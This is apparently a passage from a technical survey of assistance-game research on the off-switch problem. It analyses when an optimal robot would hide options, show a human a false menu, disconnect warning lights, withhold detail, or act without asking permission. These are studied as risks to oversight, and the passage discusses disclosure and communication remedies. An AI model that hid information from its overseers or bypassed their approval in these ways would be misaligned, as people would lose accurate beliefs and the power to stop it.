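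This result does not contradict Good's theorem on free evidence, though it may seem to, because that theorem concerns a single decision maker. Here the robot uses facts that the human lacks to decide what to hide, so its choice also gives her evidence.

If the robot could tell her those facts, it would not have to hide anything. Theorem 4.5 covers games in which the robot can send the human enough different messages to report anything it might observe. Every such game has an optimal pair without interfering actions. In that pair, the robot reports everything it observes, so the argument behind Theorem 4.2 applies again.

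Communication removes the robot's reason to hide options only if the robot can send enough information. In the software game, its report must identify one of 1,023 possible sets of compatible versions. Suppose it could send only a single version number, and always sent the lowest-numbered compatible one. Because the robot doesn't know which versions are available, nearly half the time it would name one that the human can't download. She would succeed about 79 per cent of the time using this message together with the full list, and the robot would still do better to shorten the list.

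Theorem 4.5 also assumes that messages take no effort and that she understands them and acts on them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, because reading takes time and effort and they expect people and robots to misunderstand each other sometimes. They therefore think that interference remains relevant even where a robot can send text messages. In the software game, the shortened list already earns the maximum of 1, so hiding the versions would be better than reporting them if reading a compatibility report took her any effort at all. Garber and colleagues find that adding a limited communication channel to their version of the off-switch game can make the robot defer to the human less in optimal play.

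### Judging the whole policy

A human who knows how the robot decides what to hide can learn from what is missing. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list, unlike the full one, shows her which available versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give another definition, for policies. A policy interferes with observations if, at some time step, the robot could have followed a different rule that had the same effects on the world and the same rewards but gave a human who knew the rule a strictly more informative observation.

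Under this definition, the full list is no longer more informative than the shortened one, because neither can be turned into the other. The full list shows her every available version but not which ones work, while the shortened list shows her which ones work but leaves her unsure about the rest. Emmons and colleagues conclude that hiding the incompatible versions is interference at the level of actions but not at the level of policies.

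Their formal game contains a small exception to this. At least one version always works, so the shortened list is never empty, and the robot could use an empty list as a code for "only version 1 is compatible". A human who knew the code would learn slightly more than she does from plain hiding, so plain hiding does, strictly speaking, interfere at the policy level. This hardly affects their point, because the more informative policy also hides versions.

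The policy-level definition also covers physical actions. Suppose the robot knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle in front of the human would change nothing except that she would learn the door is locked, so not trying it counts as interference. A robot that overwrites a vague temperature signal with its own estimate, though, may not be interfering at the policy level, even if each overwrite is an interfering action. Whether it interferes at that level depends on how much a human who knows the policy can learn from the number she sees.

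By Theorem 4.7, every assistance game has an optimal pair in which the robot's policy does not interfere in this sense. The proof again relies on the human garbling what she sees, but there are infinitely many policies, so one might keep finding a more informative one. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by choosing, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average, as measured by entropy. A more informative policy would leave her even less uncertain, so none can exist.

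*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) had already described a class of games in which more information benefits every player, including games with a common payoff. But the players in those games all move once and at the same time, so none of them can affect what the others see. Theorem 4.7 allows for such effects, but it guarantees only that one non-interfering optimal pair exists. The robot may interfere in other optimal pairs.

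### What the human knows about the robot's policy

If the human knows the robot's policy and the rules of the game, she can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even when the robot interferes. Beliefs are calibrated when, for example, 30 per cent of the things she gives a 30 per cent chance turn out to be true. She treats the robot as a part of her environment that follows a known rule, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the robot changes its policy between rounds, she must know its starting policy and how it learns. If she isn't sure which policy the robot follows, her beliefs can still be calibrated as long as the probabilities she gives the possible policies are calibrated.

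Suppose version 7 is missing from her list. It may be available but incompatible, compatible but unavailable, or neither available nor compatible, and in the formal game these three cases are equally likely. A human who knows the policy will correctly put the chance that version 7 is available at one third. Someone who thinks the list is complete will be certain that version 7 is unavailable, and will be wrong one time in three.

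Emmons and colleagues write "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy becomes less certain, but her beliefs remain calibrated. That reason does not apply to a human who takes the list at face value. She also gets a working version every time, but she may form a false belief about version 7. That belief has no effect in the game, but in real life it might lead her to abandon a project that needs version 7 when she could have downloaded it and updated her other software. Whether the robot has deceived her depends on the definition of deception, which a later case covers.

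People rarely know a robot's policy in this sense. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the human knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. If the human did both, their AI would gain nothing by looking better than it is.

Experiments on people suggest that knowing some evidence is hidden helps much less than knowing the rule for hiding it. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment in which students guessed whether 10, 40 or 60 per cent of the balls in an urn were red, with each equally likely. A computer drew five balls at a time and showed the students every red ball, but each blue one only with a 10 per cent chance. Students who knew this rule chose the 60 per cent option in 31 per cent of their guesses, about as often as they should have. Students who knew only that some draws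 were missing chose it 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 57 per cent among students who had no warning. The students with the vague warning were also just as confident as those who knew the rule.

Even people who know the rule may fail to apply it. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants had to answer questions before they could start about how the computer selected the information it showed them, yet a substantial fraction still ignored what it left out. More people made this mistake when the calculation was more complex, and a reminder on the screen cut the error by about half. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports that many people are not sceptical enough about what a sender withholds unless they get repeated feedback. A real robot's policy is much harder to describe than the rules in these experiments, so its users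 would probably do worse.

### Warning lights and a shutdown decision

Emmons and colleagues do not apply their results to shutdown. Emmons's thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, covers observation interference and the off-switch problem separately. The example below is new.

In the running example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Suppose it is bad only if the equipment has a fault. The equipment has two warning lights. One comes on exactly when there is a fault, but the other has a broken sensor and comes on at random half the time. The robot knows from the maintenance record which sensor is broken. It cannot see the lights or talk to the human, but it can disconnect a light so that it stays dark. The human sees the lights and decides whether to allow the action.

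With both lights connected, when only one light is on it is a false alarm four times out of five, so a rational human allows the action. She stops it only when both lights are on, which catches half of the faults, and waiting for her is worth 8 − 1 = 7. If the robot disconnects the broken light and she knows this, a lit light always means a fault, so she decides correctly every time. Waiting is then worth 8, the most that any influence could achieve. The table also gives the values for a bad outcome of −50, where she stops the action as soon as one light is on.

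| What the robot does | Bad outcome worth −10 | Bad outcome worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses her | 6 | −2 |
| Waits with both lights connected | 7 | 4 |
| Disconnects the broken light, and she knows its policy | 8 | 8 |
| Disconnects the broken light, and she doesn't know | 6 | 8 |

Disconnecting a light is an interfering action, but disconnecting only the broken one does not interfere at the policy level. With stakes of +10 and −10, the robot should do this only if the human knows that it disconnects only the broken light. Otherwise she will keep treating a single lit light as a false alarm and allow everything, which is worse than if the robot had left the lights alone.

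When a bad outcome is worth −50, she doesn't need to know anything, because her habit of stopping whenever a light is on is already correct. The robot's interference then doubles the share of proposals she approves, from 40 to 80 per cent, and every additional approval is correct. Someone who saw only that the lights were off and approvals were rising could not tell this robot from one that disables warnings to get bad plans approved.

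The robot may also be wrong about which sensor is broken. If it disconnects the working light, she is left with the random one, and in the −10 case waiting is worth only 3. The robot does better by leaving both lights connected if it misidentifies the broken sensor more than one time in five. But it decides using its own estimate of how often it is wrong. If that estimate is too low, it may disconnect the working light, which could have warned her of the mistake.

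A channel with just two messages, "left" and "right", would also be worth 8 if the robot correctly identified the broken sensor. Both lights would stay connected, and she could check the sensor herself. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make AI systems disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For example, the software list could show the incompatible versions in grey instead of leaving them out.

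## Withholding detail from a person who makes mistakes

The robot with the software list hides versions because it knows something the human doesn't. Emmons and colleagues describe two more reasons for a robot to interfere with what the human sees, and both can arise when the robot has no private information. The robot may need to find out what she wants, or it may expect her to choose worse if she knows more. In these cases the human is not playing the best possible response, either because she doesn't consider what the robot can learn from her choice or because she makes mistakes.

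### A false menu that reveals a preference

Suppose a human wants to run a job on a computing cluster and must choose between two machines, called nodes. Some nodes specialise in graphics chips (GPUs) and others in ordinary processors (CPUs), which come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU node and a little about whether it is Intel or AMD, but the robot knows neither preference. It sees which node she picks, and later it has to choose between a GPU and a CPU node for her. Her choice is worth 1 if she gets the kind she prefers, and the robot's is worth 10 if it matches her preference. A wrong choice by either is worth 0.

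If the menu has one CPU node and one GPU node, the robot learns what it needs to know from her choice. If both are CPU nodes, the robot learns only whether she prefers Intel or AMD. In that case, it can alter the menu so that one of them looks like a GPU node.

Suppose all her possible preferences are equally likely. With the true menu, she gets the processor she likes, but the robot has to guess later, so the total is 1 + 5 = 6 on average. With the false menu, she picks by a label unrelated to the processor she will get, so her choice is worth only 0.5 on average. But the robot knows what to do later, so the total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The false menu gives a higher total whenever the later choice is worth more than 1.

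This works even if she knows what the robot does. If half of the mixed menus she sees are real, she still does best to pick the kind she prefers. If she doesn't know what the robot does, she will believe that her job ran on a GPU node when it didn't.

Emmons and colleagues say that a human acts naively if she picks the action with the highest immediate payoff whenever her choice affects only that payoff and what the robot sees. They state in Proposition 5.2 that in some games, every optimal pair has either a human who does not act naively or a robot that interferes at both the action and policy levels. The shortened software list did not count as interference at the policy level, because it showed her which versions were compatible. The false menu hides information without giving her anything in return.

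An honest robot could also earn 10.5 if the human used a code, picking the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, even when both are CPU nodes. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since the two would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore whether a node has the processor she likes. The proposition holds even if the robot can send her any message, because a human who acts naively will still pick her favourite processor.

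### Letting her answer

The robot has no reason to show the false menu if the human can send messages too. She can pick the processor she likes and tell the robot that she prefers GPUs, which is worth 1 + 10 = 11, more than the false menu. The message does not change her immediate payoff, so even a human who acts naively can send it. Theorem 5.3 shows that every assistance game with unlimited communication in both directions has an optimal pair of policies in which the human acts naively and assumes that the robot is honest, and the robot does not interfere at either level. The robot does not need false menus because she can send it messages, and it can pass on what it knows in its own messages instead of by hiding options.

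Like the earlier result on communication, the theorem assumes that messages take no effort. Emmons and colleagues have in mind a robot that makes many decisions for someone who would tire of answering a question about each. If reporting her preference took effort worth more than 0.5, the false menu would again be better. This seems a weak defence of false menus, because one answer about GPUs can settle many later decisions. The robot could also ask which node she would pick if a GPU node were available, and answering would hardly take her longer than choosing from a false menu.

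### A summary that beats the manual

In the other example, the human has to choose between two settings for a command, flag 1 and flag 2. One of them is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. A perfectly rational human always picks the better flag with either document and gets 4 on average.

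A noisily rational human picks the better flag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much better she believes it to be. Here a larger β means fewer mistakes, the opposite of its meaning in the off-switch game. At β = 1 the results are:

| What she reads | Believed difference | Chance of a mistake | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.09% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
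| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The two rows for the manual average 3.86, so she does better with the summary. Nearly all of her losses with the manual come from the close decisions, where she knows that little is at stake and errs more than a quarter of the time. The summary averages the stakes, so she treats every decision as fairly important. This gains her 0.25 when the true difference is 1 and loses her 0.12 when it is 7, for an average gain of about 0.07.

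Emmons and colleagues proved that a robot without private information never has to interfere with what the human sees, but their proof relies on a rational human's ability to ignore extra detail. A noisily rational human lacks this ability because her error rate depends on how much she thinks is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues also give a more intuitive reason, that the manual is easier to misread because it is longer and more complicated. Their calculation doesn't include this effect, so in the model a one-line manual with the exact values would harm her just as much.

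The same numbers can describe a shutdown decision. Suppose a robot proposes an action worth +7, +1, −1 or −7, all equally likely, and the human can allow it or stop it. If the robot tells her the exact value, waiting for her answer is worth 1.86. If it tells her only whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 1.93, so a robot that maximises her expected payoff will withhold the exact value. She will then allow the action worth −7 in 1.8 per cent of cases instead of 0.09 per cent, about twenty times as often. Anyone who wants an off switch mainly to protect against rare disasters would prefer her to know the exact value.

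### How reliable the robot thinks she is

One might expect simplification to help the people who make the most mistakes. In this model it does the reverse:

| β (larger means fewer mistakes) | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 1.3 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

A human with a low β chooses well only when she knows that the stakes are high, and she can't tell this from the summary. The manual is better when β is below about 0.77, by as much as 0.34. Above that, the summary is better, but never by more than 0.09. A robot that doesn't know how reliable the human is therefore risks more by withholding the detail than by giving it.

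Emmons and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for all single decisions. When β is low enough, the human does at least as well with more information. When β is high enough, she does better without it if the information never changes which option is best. (The inequality in their Proposition E.2 is reversed, but the proof gives the direction stated here.) If the information can change which option is best, a human with a high enough β should have it.

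Proposition 6.3 states that for every β above zero, some game without private information requires the robot to interfere at both levels. The proof rescales the payoffs in the flag example for each β. This works because multiplying every payoff by ten affects the human's choices in the same way as multiplying β by ten. The proof does not show that withholding helps for every β in a given game.

*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example. Option A is better by 4 half of the time, and option B is better by 5 or by 3 a quarter of the time each. With β = ln 2, a human who learns the exact difference gets 3.761 on average, and one who can't tell the 5 from the 3 gets 3.765. As in the flag example, the human does better with less detail, but the gain is tiny.

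Their main result concerns a sender with its own interests, such as a shopping site that wants people to buy. The site does best by putting the same badge on every sufficiently good product and revealing the quality of the rest. If buyers are rational, it should extend the badge to more products until the badge only just persuades people to buy. A noisily rational buyer who is only just persuaded buys half the time, so the site should badge fewer products and reveal the quality of more. The prosecutor in the earlier trial has the same problem, because a "guilty" result from his investigation leaves the judge exactly undecided. Human error can therefore lead a selfish sender to reveal more and a well-meaning robot to reveal less, so the amount a robot withholds is poor evidence of its motives.

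### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the robot has private information and the human makes mistakes. She chooses one of five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. She sees one quality of every product, and the robot sees the other quality of some of them. The robot can hide products, and she picks from the rest, favouring those that look better to her but making random mistakes. She draws no conclusions from which products are missing. The robot does best by hiding the products that score lowest on the quality she can't see, counting it as 0.5 where the robot can't see it either.

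The experiment used 30,000 trials for each setting. In one set of runs, the robot saw the second qualities of two products, and β, which sets how reliably the person chooses, took nine values from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01 the person chose almost at random, and the robot did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her even though it knew less than she did. As she became more reliable, hiding products wasted more of her knowledge, so the robot did better by hiding fewer.

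In the other runs, the number of second qualities the robot saw varied from none to five. When it saw none, each product it hid lowered the payoff. The more it saw, the more it gained from hiding products, up to a limit.

Some extreme cases can be worked out exactly. A reliable human here is one who always picks the visible product that scores highest on the quality she sees:

| Products hidden | Random human, robot sees 2 | Reliable human, robot sees 0 | Reliable human, robot sees 2 | Reliable human, robot sees 5 |
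|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the robot sees two qualities and wrongly thinks that the person chooses at random, it hides four products and she gets 1.21 instead of 1.35. It will also never discover its mistake, because with only one product left, she can't show how well she chooses. The summary in the flag example at least leaves her a choice that depends on which flag is better.

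### The same choices without any mistakes

Whether withholding helps her depends on why she sometimes picks the option that looks worse. Feng and colleagues note that the formula for a noisily rational human has the same form as the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of choice. In the usual reading of that model, people make no mistakes. They sometimes pick the option that looks worse because they have tastes that the observer can't see.

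On this reading, a human who picks the "worse" flag when the difference is only 1 has a good reason of her own. The manual helps her because she can follow her taste when the difference is small and set it aside when it is 7. With β = 1, the standard formula for her expected payoff gives the manual an advantage of 0.14, about twice the summary's advantage on the other reading. Her choices are the same on both readings, so a robot that sees only her choices cannot tell whether the summary protects her from errors or stops her from getting what she wants.

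Under other models of error, withholding detail can help or hurt. Benavoli and colleagues model a human who prefers one option only if it beats the other by more than a threshold. Suppose she tosses a coin otherwise. With a threshold of 2, the flag example is worth 3.75 with the manual and 4 with the summary. With a threshold of 5, it is still worth 3.75 with the manual but only 2 with the summary, because the difference of 4 is now below her threshold and she tosses a coin.

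Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, consider a person who finds it tiring to take in information, and a well-meaning adviser who cares only about the quality of her decisions. They prove that full information is always best when there is only one issue to learn about, but that with several, the adviser may do better by withholding some information so that she attends to the rest. Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), models her effort as a constant times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after reading.

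If that constant is 2, a human with the manual in the flag example will learn which flag is better when the difference is 7, but will skim when it is 1 and be right only 75 per cent of the time. Her choices are then worth 3.875. With the summary, she can't tell which cases are safe to skim, so she reads carefully every time and her choices are worth 4. But this takes more effort, and after subtracting effort she has 3.50 with the summary and 3.56 with the manual. An adviser who gives her the summary therefore improves her decisions but leaves her worse off overall. A robot that shared her whole payoff, including effort, would give her the manual.

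Some mistakes come from inexperience. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who learns what she likes by trying things, while the robot sees only what she asks for. If the robot treats her as noisily rational, it gives her whatever she has asked for most often. The paper proves that the two can then get stuck permanently on a worse option, because early bad luck puts her off the better one and the robot mistakes this for a settled preference. Someone still learning what she likes may need the detail that a summary leaves out.

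### Tests with people

Emmons and colleagues leave other models of error and tests with human subjects to future work. Research on information overload gives some support to their intuition about long manuals. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) cites reviews from several fields which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. The way information is presented also matters. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) describes experiments in which people did not always choose the cheapest index fund even when the fees were easier to find. It also describes a field experiment in which displaying accumulated fees more clearly did change payday borrowers' behaviour.

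*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared two kinds of summary in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and took notes, which a language model condensed on request into either the gist or a more literal record. People chose more accurately with the assistant than without it. Gist summaries were associated with more efficient use of the evidence, and the more literal ones with more exploration. But participants had already seen every fact that a summary left out, so the assistant hid nothing from them.

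*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of hiding options. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which they chose where to put water on a spreading wildfire. An AI scored the possible moves, and the system allowed only those that scored close to the best. With the right cut-off, people did about 30 per cent better than on their own and 2.3 per cent better than the AI alone. As in the product simulation, the best results came from removing some options but leaving the person a real choice. Players could still see the forbidden moves, shown in faded colours, but could not choose them.

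None of these experiments varied only whether people knew how much was at stake. A test of the flag example would have to do that, and measure whether people were happy with their choices as well as how often they picked the higher-scoring option.

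## Asking or not asking as a signal: the file deletion game

A robot can influence the human's answer without sending her a message or changing what she sees. If it asks for permission only in some situations, and she knows which, she can infer something about the current situation from its asking. Garber and colleagues study this in the partially observable off-switch game, a version of the off-switch game in which both players may be unsure what the action is worth.

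Chance draws a state of the world, and each player sees something that depends on it. The robot then has its usual three moves. The human is rational, answering takes no effort, and both players know the rules and the odds. The value of the action can now depend on facts that only the robot has seen.

### Two kinds of code

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files with the robot's help. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has code that works on only one of them, either legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. She knows the version, the robot knows the code, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

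| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that has version 1.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the robot always asks, she can base her decision only on the version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

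The two do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. It works, but she would have refused it because she couldn't rule out a crash. On version 2.0 she would have allowed the legacy code anyway, so not asking makes no difference.

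The incentive to wait, Δ, now depends on what the robot has seen. When it has modern code, waiting is worth 2.5 and its other two moves are worth 0, so Δ is 2.5. When it has legacy code, waiting is worth −0.5 and bypassing her is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative with a rational human who knows what the action is worth to her. The human in this game is just as rational but has only half the information she needs to work that out.

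### What she can infer from the question

Under the best rule, the robot asks only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication, because the choice to wait can give her one bit of information about what the robot saw. In this pair, though, the information changes only her beliefs. She expects the code to be worth −5 instead of −1 on version 1.0, and 5 instead of 2 on version 2.0. She would give the same answers without this inference, so the 7/4 does not depend on it.

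Under a different rule, the same inference reverses both of her answers:

| With legacy code, the robot | With modern code, the robot | Her answer on 1.0 | Her answer on 2.0 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Asks | Refuses | Allows | 1 |
| Runs it | Asks | Refuses | Allows | 1.75 |
| Switches off | Asks | Refuses | Allows | 1.25 |
| Asks | Switches off | Allows | Refuses | 0.75 |
| Runs it | Switches off | No question | No question | 0.5 |

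If the robot asks only about legacy code, a human with version 1.0 says yes when she would otherwise have said no. The robot has influenced her by raising her probability of allowing legacy code on version 1.0 from 0 to 1, even though it has said nothing about the code and hidden nothing from her.

In the third row, the robot never bypasses her, yet it does better than a robot that asks every time because it drops the legacy code that she would have wrongly allowed on version 2.0. So a robot that is banned from bypassing her can still choose which decisions to bring to her.

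She also has to know which rule the robot follows. Suppose it follows the best rule, but she believes it asks only about legacy code. She then allows modern code on version 1.0, which crashes her computer, and refuses it on version 2.0, where it would have worked. The average payoff falls from 1.75 to (3 − 1 − 5)/4 = −0.75, much less than if she had inferred nothing from the question.

*The Oversight Game* summarises the result as private information leading even aligned agents to resist shutdown. The robot with legacy code fits this description, though it bypasses the human for her own benefit. The optimal pair is by definition the best for the payoff the two share, but Garber and colleagues reply that there could still be reason to object, because this payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. For instance, she might mind a robot running code on her computer without permission,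 even when the code works.

### When the robot can always wait

Garber and colleagues give two conditions under which the robot loses nothing by always asking. The first is that the robot knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, though she need not know the whole state. Formally, the robot's observation is redundant if it carries no further information about the state given what she has seen. Proposition 4.3 states that there is then an optimal pair in which the robot always waits.

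The proof starts with the case where the robot has an exact copy of her observation. She then knows everything the robot knows, so the two lose nothing if she makes every decision. The robot's real observation is at best a degraded version of hers, so they cannot do better with it than with the copy. They also do no worse, because a robot that always waits doesn't use its observation.

The proposition also holds with the roles reversed. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never asks. In the original off-switch game her observation is not redundant, because only she knows her preferences. A robot that had learned those preferences and could see everything else she sees would not need to ask her.

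The second condition is that the robot can report everything it has seen. Garber and colleagues let each player send one message, as cheap talk, before the robot moves. By Corollary 5.6, if the robot has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always waits. In the file deletion game, the robot needs only two messages, "legacy" and "modern". The human then allows the code to run exactly when it works, which gives an average payoff of 2, the highest possible in the game.

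But if the human can tell the robot her version, the robot doesn't need to ask. It can run compatible code and drop the rest, which is also worth 2. If both can talk, the shared payoff gives no reason to prefer that she makes the final decision, so a designer who wants her to make it has to build that preference in. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does so by ranking deference to the human so far above the task that no gain on the task can outweigh it, and proves that this makes the robot corrigible in an adapted version of the single-round game. In the file deletion game, a robot that always had to wait and could not send messages would give up an average payoff of 0.75.

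### Adding one message

Since a robot that can say enough has no reason to bypass her, one might expect each extra message to make it ask more. Proposition 5.7 shows that an extra message can have the opposite effect. In the example below, the robot sees X, Y or Z, and X and Y are rare. The human sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely whatever the robot sees. The action is worth:

| She sees | Robot sees X (1%) | Robot sees Y (1%) | Robot sees Z (98%) |
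|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +500 | −1,000 | −1 |
| 2 | −1,000 | +500 | −1 |
| 3 | −1,000 | −1,000 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +1,000 | +1,000 | +10 |

These are rounded versions of the payoffs in Garber and colleagues' proof, with one correction. Their figures correspond to +1 where the table has +1.5, and with +1 a pair in which the robot always waits ties for best, so the example does not quite prove the proposition. Raising that payoff to 1.5 breaks the tie. The best the two players can do is then:

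| Messages available to the robot | Best rule for the robot | How often it waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which conveys nothing | Always wait | 100% | 7.45 |
| Two | Report X or Y and wait; act at once on Z | 2% | 9.83 |
| Three | Report what it saw and wait | 100% | 10.32 |

Without a useful message, she allows the action only when she sees 4, because in the other cases the rare disasters outweigh everything else. Under this rule, when the robot has seen Z, waiting is worth 10/4 = 2.5, slightly more than the 2.375 from acting at once.

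The second message is most useful for telling X from Y, where the stakes are highest. If the robot still wanted to wait on Z, it would have to reuse one of the two messages, say the one for Y. She would then respond as she does to Y, allowing the action when she sees 2 or 4. With Z, this is worth only (−1 + 10)/4 = 2.25, so the robot does better to act at once. It now consults her about the rare, dangerous cases but acts without asking in the common one. With a third message for Z, the robot goes back to asking every time.

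Garber and colleagues show that such a jump can occur however many messages the robot starts with, and that the share of cases in which it still waits can be arbitrarily small. But the incentive behind the jump can be tiny. In this example, a robot with two messages would earn 9.71 instead of 9.83 if it always waited. Any penalty above 0.125 for bypassing her would make it ask every time. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like this arise in practice.

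Giving the human better information can also make the robot ask less, which leaves her fewer decisions. One variant of the file deletion game has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot always asks before running the code. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking and to ask only about the other, because her answers about that kind are now good enough to make asking worthwhile. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

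### A human who reads nothing into the question

All of these optimal pairs assume a human who takes the robot's rule into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores it and allows the action if it is worth more than zero on average given her own observation, as if the robot's decision to ask had nothing to do with what it saw. They think this is often more realistic, and cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps deep about what other players would do. They also prove that finding an optimal pair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large game, whereas the human's answers are easy to work out if she ignores the robot's rule.

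A rational human who takes the rule into account can't lose from better information in optimal play. Proposition 6.3 shows that a human who ignores the rule can. In the example that proves it, she sees one of three situations, here labelled clear, doubtful and dangerous, and the robot sees A or B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| She sees | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | +1 | +1 |
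| Doubtful | +2 | −3 |
| Dangerous | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in the clear case, because in the doubtful case it is worth −0.5 on average. The robot always asks, and the payoff is 2/6 = 1/3.

If she can instead tell only whether the situation is dangerous, she allows the action in both the clear and doubtful cases, because it is worth 0.25 on average across them. The robot can then screen the doubtful cases for her by asking when it sees A and switching itself off when it sees B, which raises the payoff to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. A human who understood that the robot asks only when it sees A would get 1/2 with either view, since she would know to say yes in the doubtful case.

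If the human ignores the robot's rule, a robot that could choose her view would therefore blur it. Garber and colleagues compare this to the observation interference that Emmons and colleagues describe. With a blurred view, she approves every doubtful case that reaches her, so only the robot's screening keeps the bad ones away. If the robot correctly tells A from B with probability r, the blurred view is worth (5r − 2)/6, which is more than the full view's 1/3 only if r is above 0.8. As with the disconnected warning light, the robot would decide using its own estimate of r, and she would lose the detail that let her refuse doubtful cases herself.

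Her failure to draw the inference can also stop the robot from asking when she most needs to hear from it. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is damaged, which the human operator cannot see. The grab is worth +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The chance of damage is 30 per cent, so the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average.

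An operator who doesn't treat a question as evidence of damage will let the robot go ahead, because she would intervene only if she put the chance of damage above about 34 per cent. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and would not change her answer, so the robot doesn't ask even when it knows that the bracket is damaged, and the stack then usually falls into the aisle. If both understood that the robot asks only about damaged brackets, she would stop it whenever it asked. The problem arises partly because Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, whereas Garber and colleagues' robot could also switch itself off and prevent the accident without her attention.

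Tong would fix this by designing the interface so that a question serves as a credible warning, for instance by keeping questions scarce. This conflicts with the simplest safety rule, that the robot should always ask. If the robot asked about every grab and could say nothing more, the human would learn nothing from the question and would approve the dangerous grabs with the rest.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn what the robot's questions mean. Tong considers an operator who ignores a question in the round it is asked but takes it into account from the next round on. If the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged, one question is enough to make her stop later grabs, though the first grab still goes ahead. If the robot never asks, she has to learn from the accidents. In the example, nine out of ten grabs from a damaged shelf end with a dropped item or a toppled stack.

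## Acting before the human can answer

In the file deletion game, the robot skipped the question when it knew something the human didn't. It can also have reason to skip the question when she knows everything that matters and would answer perfectly. The models so far have mostly assumed that asking her has no downside, that she answers immediately, that the robot can't learn what she wants in any other way, and that the game ends after one decision. Without these assumptions, the robot may act before she has a chance to stop it.

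The calculations below are new unless a source is named. Most use the running example, in which an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2.

### What a question costs

A perfectly rational human's answer raises the expected payoff from 6 to 8, so the robot asks only if the time and interruption cost less than 2. The limit depends on how sure the robot is:

| Chance that the action is good | Highest cost at which the robot asks |
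|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 95% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

If asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.5, the robot asks only when it estimates the chance of a good outcome at between 5 and 95 per cent. It acts without asking when the chance is higher and switches itself off when the chance is lower.

This is often what the human would want. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each cup would be useless. But the robot applies the limit using its own estimates. If it puts the chance at 96 per cent when it is really 80, it will skip the question to save 0.5, and she will get 6 instead of 7.5. It can also underestimate the harm. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 justifies giving up as much as 10 to ask, but a robot that thinks the loss would be 10 will give up no more than 0.1.

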